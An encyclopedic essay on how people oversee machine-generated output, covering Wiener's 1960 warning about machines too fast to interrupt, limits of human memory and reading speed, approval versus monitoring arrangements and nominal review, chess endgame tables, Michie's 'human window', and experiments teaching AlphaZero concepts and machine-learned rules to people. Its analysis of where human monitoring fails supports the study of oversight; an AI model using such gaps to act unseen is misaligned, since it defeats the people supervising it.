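# Human Oversight of Machine-Generated Knowledge and the Limits of Human Understanding

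## What it means to follow, interpret and check a machine's output

Human oversight of machine-generated knowledge means people supervising the results that computers produce, such as chess moves, diagnostic rules, proofs, program code, alarms and decisions about money. People usually assume that a supervisor could have done the work, or can at least see how someone did it. That assumption can fail with computers, because some of their output is too intricate for a person to understand and some arrives faster than anyone can read.

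### Wiener's argument and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave a lecture in December 1959 that *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by rejecting the common belief that machines can produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change a machine's course. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that learned from past games. From time to time it stopped playing and recalculated how much weight to give each factor, such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

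Wiener granted that people may come to understand any machine they can build "sooner or later", but nothing guarantees that they will do so before it finishes running, or within any given number of years. Machines already did some tasks far faster than people without being any more intelligent. So a person might work out what a machine was doing only after it had finished, and criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener concluded that understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance. Otherwise people can lose control just by being too slow, like a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can brake.

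An off switch is not enough, because someone supervising a fast machine may lack the information to use it in time. As Wiener put it, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". People act on feedback, and he compares the problem to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. The sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until he nearly drowns, is a good illustration. Wiener's example of a bottle factory set for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock, is weaker because nothing in it happens too fast for a person. The owner had six months in which he could have checked his warehouse. For machines that really are too fast to interrupt, Wiener advised making quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into them is the one people want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

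Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. In his view, the intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Contrary to Wiener, he argued, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in (Freethink, *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*).

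Arthur Samuel's reply is a fair answer to part of Wiener's article, which had compared machines to clever slaves who end up ruling their masters and revived the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would dominate mankind. Samuel was right that a checkers program has no wants of its own. But his point about where a machine's aims come from does not answer Wiener's argument about time. A program can follow its instructions exactly, add nothing of its own, and still finish before anyone has worked out what the instructions amount to. A programmer can also write a rule for learning without knowing what the program will learn. Samuel specified how his program should learn from its wins and losses, and according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, it began beating him quite early on.

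Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In later comments on Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called the fears in the 1960 article "almost paranoid" and thought events had shown them to be largely unjustified. Yet he also credited the computer with a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain, a premise Wiener's argument depends on. That gap has kept growing. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, observes that machines get faster and more accurate at particular tasks while human abilities stay about the same.

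### Three activities and two limits

A hospital ward might use a program to draw up next month's rota. The manager *follows* the program if she keeps track of each step it takes while that still matters, for example as it puts Ana on Tuesday nights and then swaps two colleagues to cover a weekend. She *interprets* the rota if she can explain in human concepts why it came out as it did, for example that Ana has Tuesday nights because the dialysis machine runs then and few others can operate it. She *checks* the rota if she establishes whether it is correct, by counting that every shift has enough staff and that nobody exceeds the legal hours. She can do this counting by hand, without knowing anything about how the program works.

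A person can follow, interpret or check an output without doing the other two. Someone can follow every step of a long calculation without understanding why the answer is what it is. A convincing interpretation can accompany a wrong result, as when the manager has an excellent reason for Ana's Tuesdays but the rota breaks the rule on rest between shifts. Checking only tests the output against a written standard. If nobody recorded that one nurse has to collect a child at five, a rota that has that nurse working then can still pass, which is a small example of Wiener's colorful imitation.

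Either complexity or volume can prevent people from following a machine's output. An output may be so complex that a person with unlimited time still could not see why it is right. The AI researcher Donald Michie spoke of a "human window", the range of memory use and calculation within which a program's workings can make sense to people. Or each piece of the output may be easy to understand, but there are too many pieces to get through. More hours or more staff will deal with volume but not with complexity, so the two cases can be told apart by asking whether these would help. Wiener's argument is almost wholly about time. His phrase "sooner or later" allows that people might be able to understand any output eventually, however complex, and he offered no evidence for or against this.

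### How much a person can hold, read and decide

Complexity is a problem because people can keep so little in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items, and *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on building human limits into machines, still uses his 7 ± 2. Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments in 2001 and arrived at about four for tasks in which people cannot rehearse or group the items. An item is a "chunk", anything a person already knows as a unit. Miller described a man who had learned to recode strings of ones and zeros into larger numbers and could then repeat 40 binary digits without a mistake. The limit is on the number of chunks, and training makes the chunks bigger, which is why experts grasp things that baffle beginners. This also suggests that an output could baffle experts too if it does not break up into units that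 any human training provides.

The best estimate of reading speed comes from Marc Brysbaert's 2019 analysis, which pooled 190 studies with more than 18,000 participants. It found that adults silently reading English non-fiction average 238 words a minute, or about four a second. Keeping up with a system that writes 100 words a second would therefore take about 25 people reading without pause. If the system ran day and night and the readers worked eight-hour shifts, it would take 75, without allowing for breaks.

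Even that is optimistic, because Brysbaert's average is for ordinary reading, not checking for errors. Adding readers can also get all the text read but leave nobody who understands the whole. If a statement in one reader's share contradicts a statement in another's, none of the 25 readers sees both.

People also act on information slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information rate of human behavior at about 10 bits a second. A choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits, so a choice between two carries one bit. Their example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is 10 keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is predictable enough that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that the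 typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. Speaking, memorizing digits and solving a Rubik's cube have rates of a similar order.

The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits a second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* explains that this figure comes from the cones in one eye, about 6 million cells that each pass on some 270 bits a second. A hundred million bits therefore come in for each one that shows up in behavior.

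Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit. Britton Sauerbrei, also a neuroscientist, found the estimated limit "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025). *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) provides older evidence against a single constant, because it found that when people track a moving target by hand, the rate at which they process surprises rises with the task's difficulty.

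Comparisons with electronics need some care. The New York Times (2024) compared the human rate of 10 bits a second with a typical American home connection, which downloads 262 million bits a second. But a download rate counts every bit, useful or not, while the human figure counts only what changes the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) illustrates this with the typist, for whom pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. The figure also doesn't measure understanding. A reviewer who chooses between "approve" and "reject" expresses at most one bit each time, so 10 bits a second would allow ten verdicts a second. Nobody would call that review, because a reviewer needs time to reach each verdict.

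### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number of 21 digits, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that the number was not prime, but nobody had found its factors. The search reportedly took Cole "three years of Sundays". Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm his answer in well under an hour.

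With computers, the gap between finding an answer and checking it becomes enormous. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, a 250-digit test number, using roughly 2,700 years of processor time spread over many machines. Multiplying the two factors back together takes an ordinary computer a tiny fraction of a second, because it is one calculation rather than a search through a vast space of possibilities. The checker also doesn't need to trust the source, since the multiplication is just as conclusive if the factors came from a lucky guess or a buggy program. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language, bring the same advantage to mathematics in general.

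Other claims are harder to check. A person can confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 500 kilometers by adding up its legs. Confirming that no shorter route exists means ruling out all the other routes, and there may be no way to do that much faster than the original search. Some claims take a lot of work to check because they have to be tested in the world. To check a recommendation on where to dig a well, for example, someone has to dig the well. Even a test that takes a person ten seconds takes almost 280 hours for 100,000 outputs. A second program can run the test instead, but then somebody has to check that program, which is worth doing if it is much simpler than the system it tests.

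It is especially hard to guarantee that a program will never do something. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) builds on a classic result in the theory of computation that no general procedure can take an arbitrary program and predict what it will do. This seems to rule out a universal test for safety, but it leaves open a proof about a particular program, especially one that its designers wrote with the proof in mind. The paper also acknowledges that people run programs on their phones every day without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen.

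### Opacity, and where to put the person

Philosophers discuss much of this as *epistemic opacity*, a term from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation. In his 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them, given the kind of being they are. Opacity depends on the person and the time. For example, code that is clear to its author can later be opaque to her replacement. Only relevant steps count, so a process is not opaque to a bank clerk merely because he does not know the voltages in the processor.

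In these terms, Wiener's concession is that perhaps no machine is essentially opaque, but any machine may be opaque while it runs. Essential opacity, the stronger condition, is not limited to complex processes. A simulation made of a trillion additions contains no difficult step, yet one person checking an addition every second would need more than 31,000 years. With enough people, the check would be possible but expensive, whereas an output that fits no human concept stays opaque however many people look at it.

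Since supervisors seldom know every relevant step, an organization has to decide at what stage they will exercise control. It can require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human "in the loop", but the system can then run no faster than its reviewers. It can let the system act while a person monitors it and intervenes in exceptional cases, which is called having a human "on the loop". It can audit finished decisions, which works if someone can still undo the harm or at least correct the next batch. Or it can set limits and purposes beforehand and let the system run within them, as Wiener advised for machines that nobody can interrupt.

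The choice between approval and monitoring usually comes down to arithmetic. Suppose an office handles 10,000 applications a day and a proper look at one takes five minutes. Approving every case takes 833 hours of work a day, or more than 100 full-time reviewers. If the system flags one case in a hundred for attention, a single person can nearly manage the flagged ones in a working day. The other 9,900 go through unseen. Whether there are mistakes among them depends on the flagging rule, and monitoring is only as good as somebody's earlier check of that rule. Where the harm comes quickly, Wiener's condition applies as well:

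time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done

If the left side is larger, the monitor is a witness.

Approval of each decision can become a formality, even though it looks like the stricter arrangement. If the reviewers in that office have 20 seconds a case instead of five minutes, seven people can sign off all 10,000, and every application still has a human decision on record. This is *nominal review*: approval by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. It can be hard to distinguish from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a later interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger of machines getting the upper hand "essentially intellectual laziness", which is a harsh judgment on a reviewer who has only 20 seconds a case.

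The information measure gives a rough estimate of how much such a reviewer adds. A reviewer who rejects one case in a hundred contributes about 0.08 bits per decision. One who approves everything contributes none, because the outcomes are the same as the system would have produced alone. Nobody can tell from the signatures whether every application was sound or no one had time to read them.

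## Chess tables and programs that experts could not follow

In Toronto in 1977, two strong chess players repeatedly tried and failed to beat a computer from winning positions. More time did not help them, though it would help a reviewer who has 20 seconds a case. The computer played from an *endgame table*, a stored list that gives the result and the best move for every position with a few particular pieces left on the board. The computer's moves were the best available, but neither the players nor the man who built the table could explain them.

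### Building a table backwards

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories and a co-creator of the Unix operating system, built the table for king and queen against king and rook. Chess books had treated this ending as a win for the queen since the eighteenth century. The usual method is to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, separate it from the rook, and then win the rook by attacking both at once with the queen.

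In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) recalls Thompson explaining to him how the table is built. A program lists every legal arrangement of the four pieces and marks those in which the game is already over with a zero. It then takes back one move from each of these and marks the resulting positions with a one, because the player with the queen can finish the game from there in one move. Next, it marks with a two the positions in which the player with the rook has to move and every legal move leads to a position marked one.

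The program repeats these steps, with a higher number each time, until it finds nothing new to mark. It has to treat the two players differently because the attacker needs only one good move to win, while the defender loses only if every available move loses. Positions that never get a number are draws or wins for the rook. The job took half a day on a mainframe, and more than 90 percent of the positions got a number. The highest number was 61 half-moves, so the player with the queen never needs more than 31 moves to give checkmate or capture the rook.

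Friedel puts the number of positions at 1.9 million, while Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, give four million, probably because they count each arrangement twice, once for each player's turn. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, explain that two kings can stand in 462 different ways, not counting rotations and reflections of the board. Each of the other two pieces has 64 squares, so there are 462 × 64 × 64 = 1,892,352 arrangements, or about 3.8 million if either player can be next to move.

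The method uses no chess strategy. The program needs only the rules and a way to recognize the end of the game, so no one ever gave it a plan that it could later report.

### Toronto, and the players who tried afterwards

Thompson presented his program at a conference of the International Federation for Information Processing. He invited two international masters there, Hans Berliner (a former world correspondence chess champion) and Lawrence Day (the Canadian champion), to play the queen against the computer's rook. The computer always chose the move that delayed defeat the longest. According to Michie and Johnston, the two men had a winning position every time but could not win any of the games.

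Chess players learn to keep the king and rook together, because the king protects the rook from the queen. In its defense, the computer repeatedly separated them when it found a narrow line of play in which the rook survived a little longer by itself. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, but Thompson could only answer that the move was in the table.

Thompson also challenged Walter Browne, an American grandmaster (the highest title in chess), to win from one of the hardest positions, 31 moves from the end. The match took place in 1977 or 1978, depending on the account. Browne had 50 moves, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. He stopped the first game after 45 moves, when he could no longer finish in time. After a week of preparation, he tried again from a rotated version of the same position and won on the 50th move.

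Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, compared both games with the table, move by move. A mistake is any move that leaves the win further away than necessary, and its size is the number of moves it wastes. Browne made 12 mistakes in each game, wasting 23 moves in the first and 19 in the second. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, so he would have needed 54 in the first game and used exactly 50 in the second. Jansen doubts that the week of study made much difference, because the two games were similar for 31 moves and Browne then seems to have been a little lucky to find a repeating pattern that led straight to the win.

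Jansen's analysis of 24 games between masters explains why books called such a hard ending easy. The players with the queen wasted an average of 0.72 moves per turn, and the players with the rook wasted 0.83. These errors roughly canceled out, and the queen won slightly faster than it would have with perfect play on both sides. For two centuries, game results had therefore suggested that masters understood the ending, but their opponents understood it no better. Jansen estimates that an average master could win within 50 moves against a perfect defender only from positions at most 14 moves from the end.

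Jansen also looked at why the ending is so hard to learn. The player with the queen usually has 20 to 25 legal moves, and typically only one of them is best. If the other pieces stay fixed and the queen is put on each square in turn, the number of moves needed to win looks random for most squares. A few of these numbers have a short explanation, such as how hard it is to avoid the rook's checks when the queen is on a particular square, but for many others Jansen found no explanation shorter than a large part of the tree of possible continuations. When the win was about 7 to 15 moves away, masters on average made no progress.

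Jansen wrote programs that looked for moves likely to confuse a human opponent, even when those moves lost slightly faster against perfect play. His subjects made bigger errors against these programs than against a standard table program.

Friedel says he once got Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov to try the ending together in a tournament press room, and they failed, though they were in a hurry. He also tells of Peter Leko, a 14-year-old guest who failed at first but worked out a method in bed in the dark and played it flawlessly against the computer at breakfast.

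If that memory is accurate, humans could understand the ending. In Paul Humphreys's terms, the table was opaque to Berliner and Day at the time, but not essentially opaque.

### Too little explanation and too much

Michie and Johnston drew a general argument from the Toronto games. A program can store its answers or work them out when it needs them. Thompson's table uses a large memory and hardly any calculation. At the opposite extreme, a program stores little beyond the rules and searches through sequences of possible moves and replies. Thompson's chess machine Belle played whole games this way. It examined several million positions for each move and could beat 499 out of 500 chess players.

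Neither a table nor a look-ahead program can usefully explain a move. The table can only give the move again. The look-ahead program can list every calculation it made, but the list may run to a hundred million positions. Michie and Johnston compared this second problem to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where alarms and print-outs overwhelmed the operators. They called tables too "shallow" and full searches too "deep", and they separated this from how well a program performs, since a strong program can be either.

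Michie's human window is the narrow band between the extremes where both the memory and the calculation are on a human scale. The book estimates that a person can make only about 18 elementary mental discriminations a second and can store some 10 billion bits by the age of 50, with errors of perhaps 50 percent either way. Experts manage within these limits by using large chunks learned through training, so a program that people can understand has to use such chunks too. In Toronto, a suitable answer would have been that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board.

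Michie and Johnston thought that the program itself had to use concepts that people share, and that a friendlier display would not be enough. They compared improving the display to handing out powerful telescopes in Dover so that people can see the Eiffel Tower, when the curvature of the earth blocks the view. The table illustrates their point well, because a person could read all of it without finding a single reason. At one entry a second for eight hours a day, reading the four million entries would take about 140 days.

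### Air traffic, missiles and a steel mill

A table that gives facts without explanations is mostly an annoyance. Michie and Johnston imagine a chemist who wants to know why an instrument reading points to a certain compound and learns only that the table pairs the two. They worry more about tables of actions. If an air traffic system sends flights from the East Coast to Dallas for no apparent reason, its supervisors have to decide whether this is a clever strategy, like separating the king and rook in chess, or a malfunction. If a warning system reports twenty Russian missiles, the officer in charge needs to be able to ask the system for its evidence before doing anything irreversible.

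They demanded that decisions be "not only scrutable but refutable". This asks for more than an explanation, since the officer needs an answer he can test, such as one that names a radar station he can telephone. The chess table is easier to test than its reputation suggests, because anyone who doubts that a position is a win in 20 moves can have the table play both sides and count the moves. An air traffic controller cannot check a decision this way, because he cannot replay the same traffic.

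Michie and Johnston opposed what they called the "technomorphic" view, which holds that machines and brains have different strengths and so work best with different methods. On this view, a programmer has no reason to copy the world champion's inability to hold a million positions in his head. They accepted that this was how to get the most out of a machine. But they argued that machines were getting cheaper and people were not, so it made sense to give up some performance to keep people able to understand the system.

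They did not want this everywhere. A program that schedules jobs better than a project manager can stay a black box, as long as the manager is content with the schedules. But they also described a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could not explain its diagnoses. Doctors kept using it only because their superiors insisted, and had no confidence in it even though it could have saved lives. That example only partly supports their case, since good evidence of the program's accuracy might have reassured the doctors as much as an explanation would.

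A stronger example comes from the Dutch steel company Hoogovens. Van Emden and Vellino retell it from a 1977 *New Scientist* report in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, a paper that revives Michie's idea. A hot-strip mill passes a slab of steel through a series of rollers, each faster than the last, and an error in their speeds can bring the whole line to an expensive halt. Hoogovens put a computer in charge and, when the results disappointed, kept the human operators on to override it if it seemed about to fail. The operators could not understand what the line did under computer control. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working as intended, but after they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

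### Do intelligible programs cost more?

Michie and Johnston expected to pay for intelligibility in performance. Van Emden and Vellino argue that, for some tasks, concepts make a program cheaper. They compare four ways to play queen against rook:

- a table that lists a move for every position;
- a full search through all possible continuations;
- rules that assign a move to each class of similar positions;
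- rules that assign a subgoal to each class of positions, such as confining the enemy king, followed by a short search for a way to reach it.

Each program is a point on a graph of the memory it needs against the processor steps it takes. The only programs worth considering are the ones that no other program beats on both counts, and these form a curve that economists call a Pareto frontier. A slow search that uses little memory speeds up greatly if it stores some of its results, and a huge table shrinks greatly if the program does a little work to decompress it. Both changes bring diminishing returns, so on logarithmic scales the curve bends towards the corner where memory and processing are both low.

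Computers of a given price also trade speed against memory, but their curve bends the other way. The cheapest computer that can do the job therefore lies where the two curves just touch. Van Emden and Vellino place this point nearer to the programs with rules and subgoals than to the pure table or the pure search.

They also define the human window more precisely. A printed table is *human-executable* because a person could use it like a telephone directory, but they could not make sense of the bare moves. The rules of chess with an instruction to search everything are *human-intelligible*, and a person can easily check that such a program is correct, but nobody could carry out the search. The human window is where the two ranges overlap, and someone has to find out for each task whether they do.

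The cost argument has an acknowledged practical weakness. It assumes a market with computers of every size down to almost nothing, whereas even the cheapest real machine can hold the whole queen-against-rook table. The argument matters more for the full game, which has around 10⁵⁰ legal positions and would need a table of 10⁵¹ bytes at ten bytes per position. More fundamentally, the argument shows that an economical program will compress its knowledge, but it does not guarantee that people will recognize the resulting concepts.

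### Learning from a table

John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame quarterly *EG*, made the most serious early attempt to learn an ending from a machine. In 1983 EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* gave a winning line from Thompson's table for two bishops against a knight. Players had believed since the nineteenth century that the side with the knight could draw in a defensive position described by Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz. The table showed that the bishops nearly always win, though this can take 66 moves.

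Roycroft studied the ending by working with the table at length, and divided a sample win into five phases. Michie's group later tested him, and Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he could not master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". This is only one case, and because they considered him the world's leading endgame scholar, his result is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary supervisor could manage.

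The group then chose an ending they expected to be harder, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a perfectly played win of 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed the poor response to awe at the complexity. That may be so, but some grandmasters may have had unrelated reasons for not replying.

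The project also had trouble checking the table itself. The authors wrote that the only known way to validate one was to build another from scratch and compare them. When they moved their software to new computers, the old and new systems disagreed, and finding the errors took five months. In principle, a short program can check a table by confirming that each entry agrees with its neighbors. This takes less work than building a second table and doesn't require anyone to understand the moves. For example, every legal move from a position marked 20 must lead to a marked position, and the highest of those marks must be 19. If all the entries pass, including a similar test for draws, the table is correct, provided that the short program has the rules right.

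Michie's group hoped that a machine could extract concepts from a table and teach them to people. Their program CIGOL, the work of Stephen Muggleton, started with a much simpler problem than a 71-move win. It had to learn what makes a position with king and rook against king illegal. A position is illegal, for example, if the two kings stand next to each other. In a session reproduced in the report, a user entered two illegal positions of this kind. CIGOL first proposed a rule that was too broad, and the user rejected it. The program then invented a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and labeled it "p39". When it prompted the user for a better name, the user typed "adjacent".

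This was an advance, because nobody had given the program the idea of adjacency. But a person who already knew the idea recognized it and rejected the bad suggestion. When the researchers let the program accept all its own suggestions, it usually adopted false generalizations.

The most useful rules came from a human reader of the tables, the British grandmaster John Nunn, who published three books between 1992 and 1995 explaining more than twenty endings from Thompson's data. For queen against rook, he describes a series of defensive lines, with the rook holding the fourth row from the edge, then the third, then the second, and shows how to break each one. Some of the lines he recommends take slightly longer than the shortest win because they are more systematic and easier to remember. Michie and Johnston proposed this kind of trade, giving up a little performance for something a person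 can use. It does not always work under pressure. In 2006, Alexander Morozevich, one of the strongest players in the world, had the queen against Dmitry Jakovenko's rook and only drew.

### Wins of more than 500 moves

Tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, kings included. Friedel puts the total at five hundred trillion positions, and the compressed tables fit into less than 20 terabytes. The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves to reach checkmate. Researchers have computed only some of the eight-piece endings, where the longest known win takes 584 moves.

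An amateur who spent a minute on each move could play through the 549-move win in a little over nine hours, so its length is no obstacle. But for hundreds of moves the pieces move without any progress that a person can see. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who learned the game yesterday. Nobody has produced a set of rules like Nunn's for the longest of these endings. Such rules may exist, but these endings are the best candidate in chess for knowledge with no human window.

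Tables will not cover the full game. Thompson told Friedel that just storing the 32-piece table would require dismantling a planetary system. A program that plays whole games well must therefore use compressed knowledge of the game, so the question that van Emden and Vellino's argument left open becomes a practical one.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Its neural network estimates who is winning in a position and which moves are promising enough for a search to explore. The search covers about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as the leading conventional program of the time. AlphaZero therefore falls well between the extremes of storage and calculation, where van Emden and Vellino expected to find concepts. But any concepts it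 has are patterns of numbers in the network, and no one chose them for people to understand.

In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find some of these concepts and teach them to strong players. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they took positions in which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines its search had considered, and looked for a direction along which the chosen line consistently scored higher. They also required the direction to involve as few of the network's units as possible.

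Many directions found this way are useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. To test for novelty, they measured how well they could rebuild each direction from the network's activity on human games and from its activity on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the directions they could rebuild better from AlphaZero's games. To test for teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned the concept and trained it on a few example positions. They kept the concept if the earlier version then chose the same moves as the later one in new positions that involved the concept.

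Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built around a few of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, so they had to work out each idea from the moves, much as Roycroft had done with his table, but from a handful of selected examples.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
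| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average score rose from 24 to about 46 percent. This is encouraging because they had played chess all their lives and still improved in a short session. But each had only a dozen or so puzzles per round, and the fourth grandmaster gained just one extra correct answer. The study had no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to this type of puzzle. The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's preferred move. A grandmaster could learn to predict such moves without learning the idea that the researchers had found in the network, so the higher scores don't prove that any of them learned it.

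The filters also limit the result because the researchers showed the grandmasters only concepts that another neural network had learned from a few examples. This excluded the concepts most likely to be too hard for the grandmasters, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

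## Rules learned by machines and tested on people

The four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's concepts as example moves, without explanation. Other learning programs express what they learn as explicit rules. People can read these rules but may not understand them, and even if they do, the rules may not improve their work. Only experiments on people can settle these questions, and the results so far are mixed.

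### Decision trees for chess endings

In the late 1970s Michie set the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan a problem about the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight. A program had to decide from some features of a position whether the side with the knight would lose within a fixed number of moves. Quinlan's solution was ID3, a program that learns a *decision tree*, a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict.

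ID3 starts from positions with known results. It tries each available question on them and keeps the one that removes the most uncertainty. If a fraction *p* of the positions are lost, the uncertainty in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With 50 lost positions and 50 safe ones, the uncertainty is one bit. Suppose asking whether the knight is next to its king splits them into two groups of 50, one with 45 lost positions and the other with 5. The uncertainty within each group is then about 0.47 bits, so the question has removed about 0.53 bits. ID3 repeats the process within each group and stops when all the positions in a group have the same result.

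The trees were accurate, and a person needs no chess skill to follow one. But *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that chess experts had difficulty understanding them because they were so complex. The difficulty came from how the questions combined, not from the individual questions, which used board features that people had chosen with care. Ten yes-or-no questions can lead to 1,024 different outcomes, and a path through the tree lists ten facts about a position without showing why, together, they mean it is lost.

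Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, offered a remedy in 1982, using the chess ending of king and pawn against king. First, a person who knew the ending broke the problem into parts that players already have words for, such as whether the pawn can outrun the enemy king. ID3 then learned a small decision tree for each part, and a short tree at the top combined the answers. If ten yes-or-no questions split cleanly into two sets of five, the reader has two trees to follow with at most 32 outcomes each, and a top tree with four.

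Shapiro called this *structured induction*. It also lets an expert test each part separately. However, the expert supplies the concepts, and the machine only fills in the details.

### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for a program that learns. It meets the *weak* criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the *strong* criterion if it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the *ultra-strong* criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than people who studied only the same data.

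AlphaZero meets only the weak criterion, and ID3 meets the strong one. The ultra-strong criterion requires a comparison group, which the experiment with the grandmasters lacked.

Nobody documented a test of it for almost thirty years. Stephen Muggleton, who had written CIGOL, then ran one with several colleagues and published it in 2018. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, blame the delay on the lack of a measurable definition of comprehension. They took theirs from the reading tests that schoolchildren sit. The comprehensibility of a program, for a given group of people, is their average accuracy on new cases after they have studied the program briefly and put it away. The ultra-strong criterion then becomes

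C(*S*, *M*(*E*)) > C(*S*, *E*)

Here *E* is a set of examples, *M*(*E*) is the rule the machine learned from them, and *C* is the accuracy that the group *S* reaches after studying either the examples or the rule.

### The exothermic grandparents

In December 2016, 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück imagined that they worked in a chemistry laboratory. They saw a list of substances that two reactions, q1 and q2, turn into other substances. They also saw pairs of substances labelled "exothermic" or "not exothermic" and had to work out what the exothermic pairs had in common.

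The chemistry was fictitious. The researchers had taken a family tree and replaced "father" with q1, "mother" with q2 and people's names with pairs of letters, so that "exothermic" really meant "grandparent". Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, found four rules. One of them is:

`exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y).`

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". So X and Y are an exothermic pair if q1 turns X into some substance Z and q2 turns Z into Y. In the family tree, X is the father of Z and Z is the mother of Y, so X is Y's grandfather. The other three rules cover the remaining combinations of q1 and q2.

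Of the 43 students, 22 first looked for the rule themselves. Thirteen of them wrote down an attempt, and one got it right. The researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 in this group answered seven questions about new pairs and got an average of 1.76 right. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a second test. The 21 students who saw the rules without searching first averaged 4.33, and the difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not statistically significant.

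The score of 1.76 is lower than guessing would produce. Five of the questions were true-or-false and two had four possible answers, so a student who guessed every answer would average three. Students could also tick "don't know", and many presumably did, so part of the improvement may come from students becoming more willing to answer. Even so, 5.24 is well above three, which is good evidence that the rules helped.

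The test is weaker evidence that people could not have found the rules. Metagol uses templates for the shape of a rule, such as a chain that runs through a middle term, and the students had no such hint. The test also shows only that the students could apply the rules, not that they interpreted them, since someone can look for two-step chains in a list without thinking of grandparents.

An earlier experiment by the same group, with 78 students, came closer to testing interpretation. The students received rules for four family relations without the relations' names. They had to use the rules to answer questions and also name each relation. Half the students saw the words "mother" and "father" in the rules, and the others saw meaningless symbols. The table gives the average score out of seven.

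| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their score | Students who named it wrongly | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

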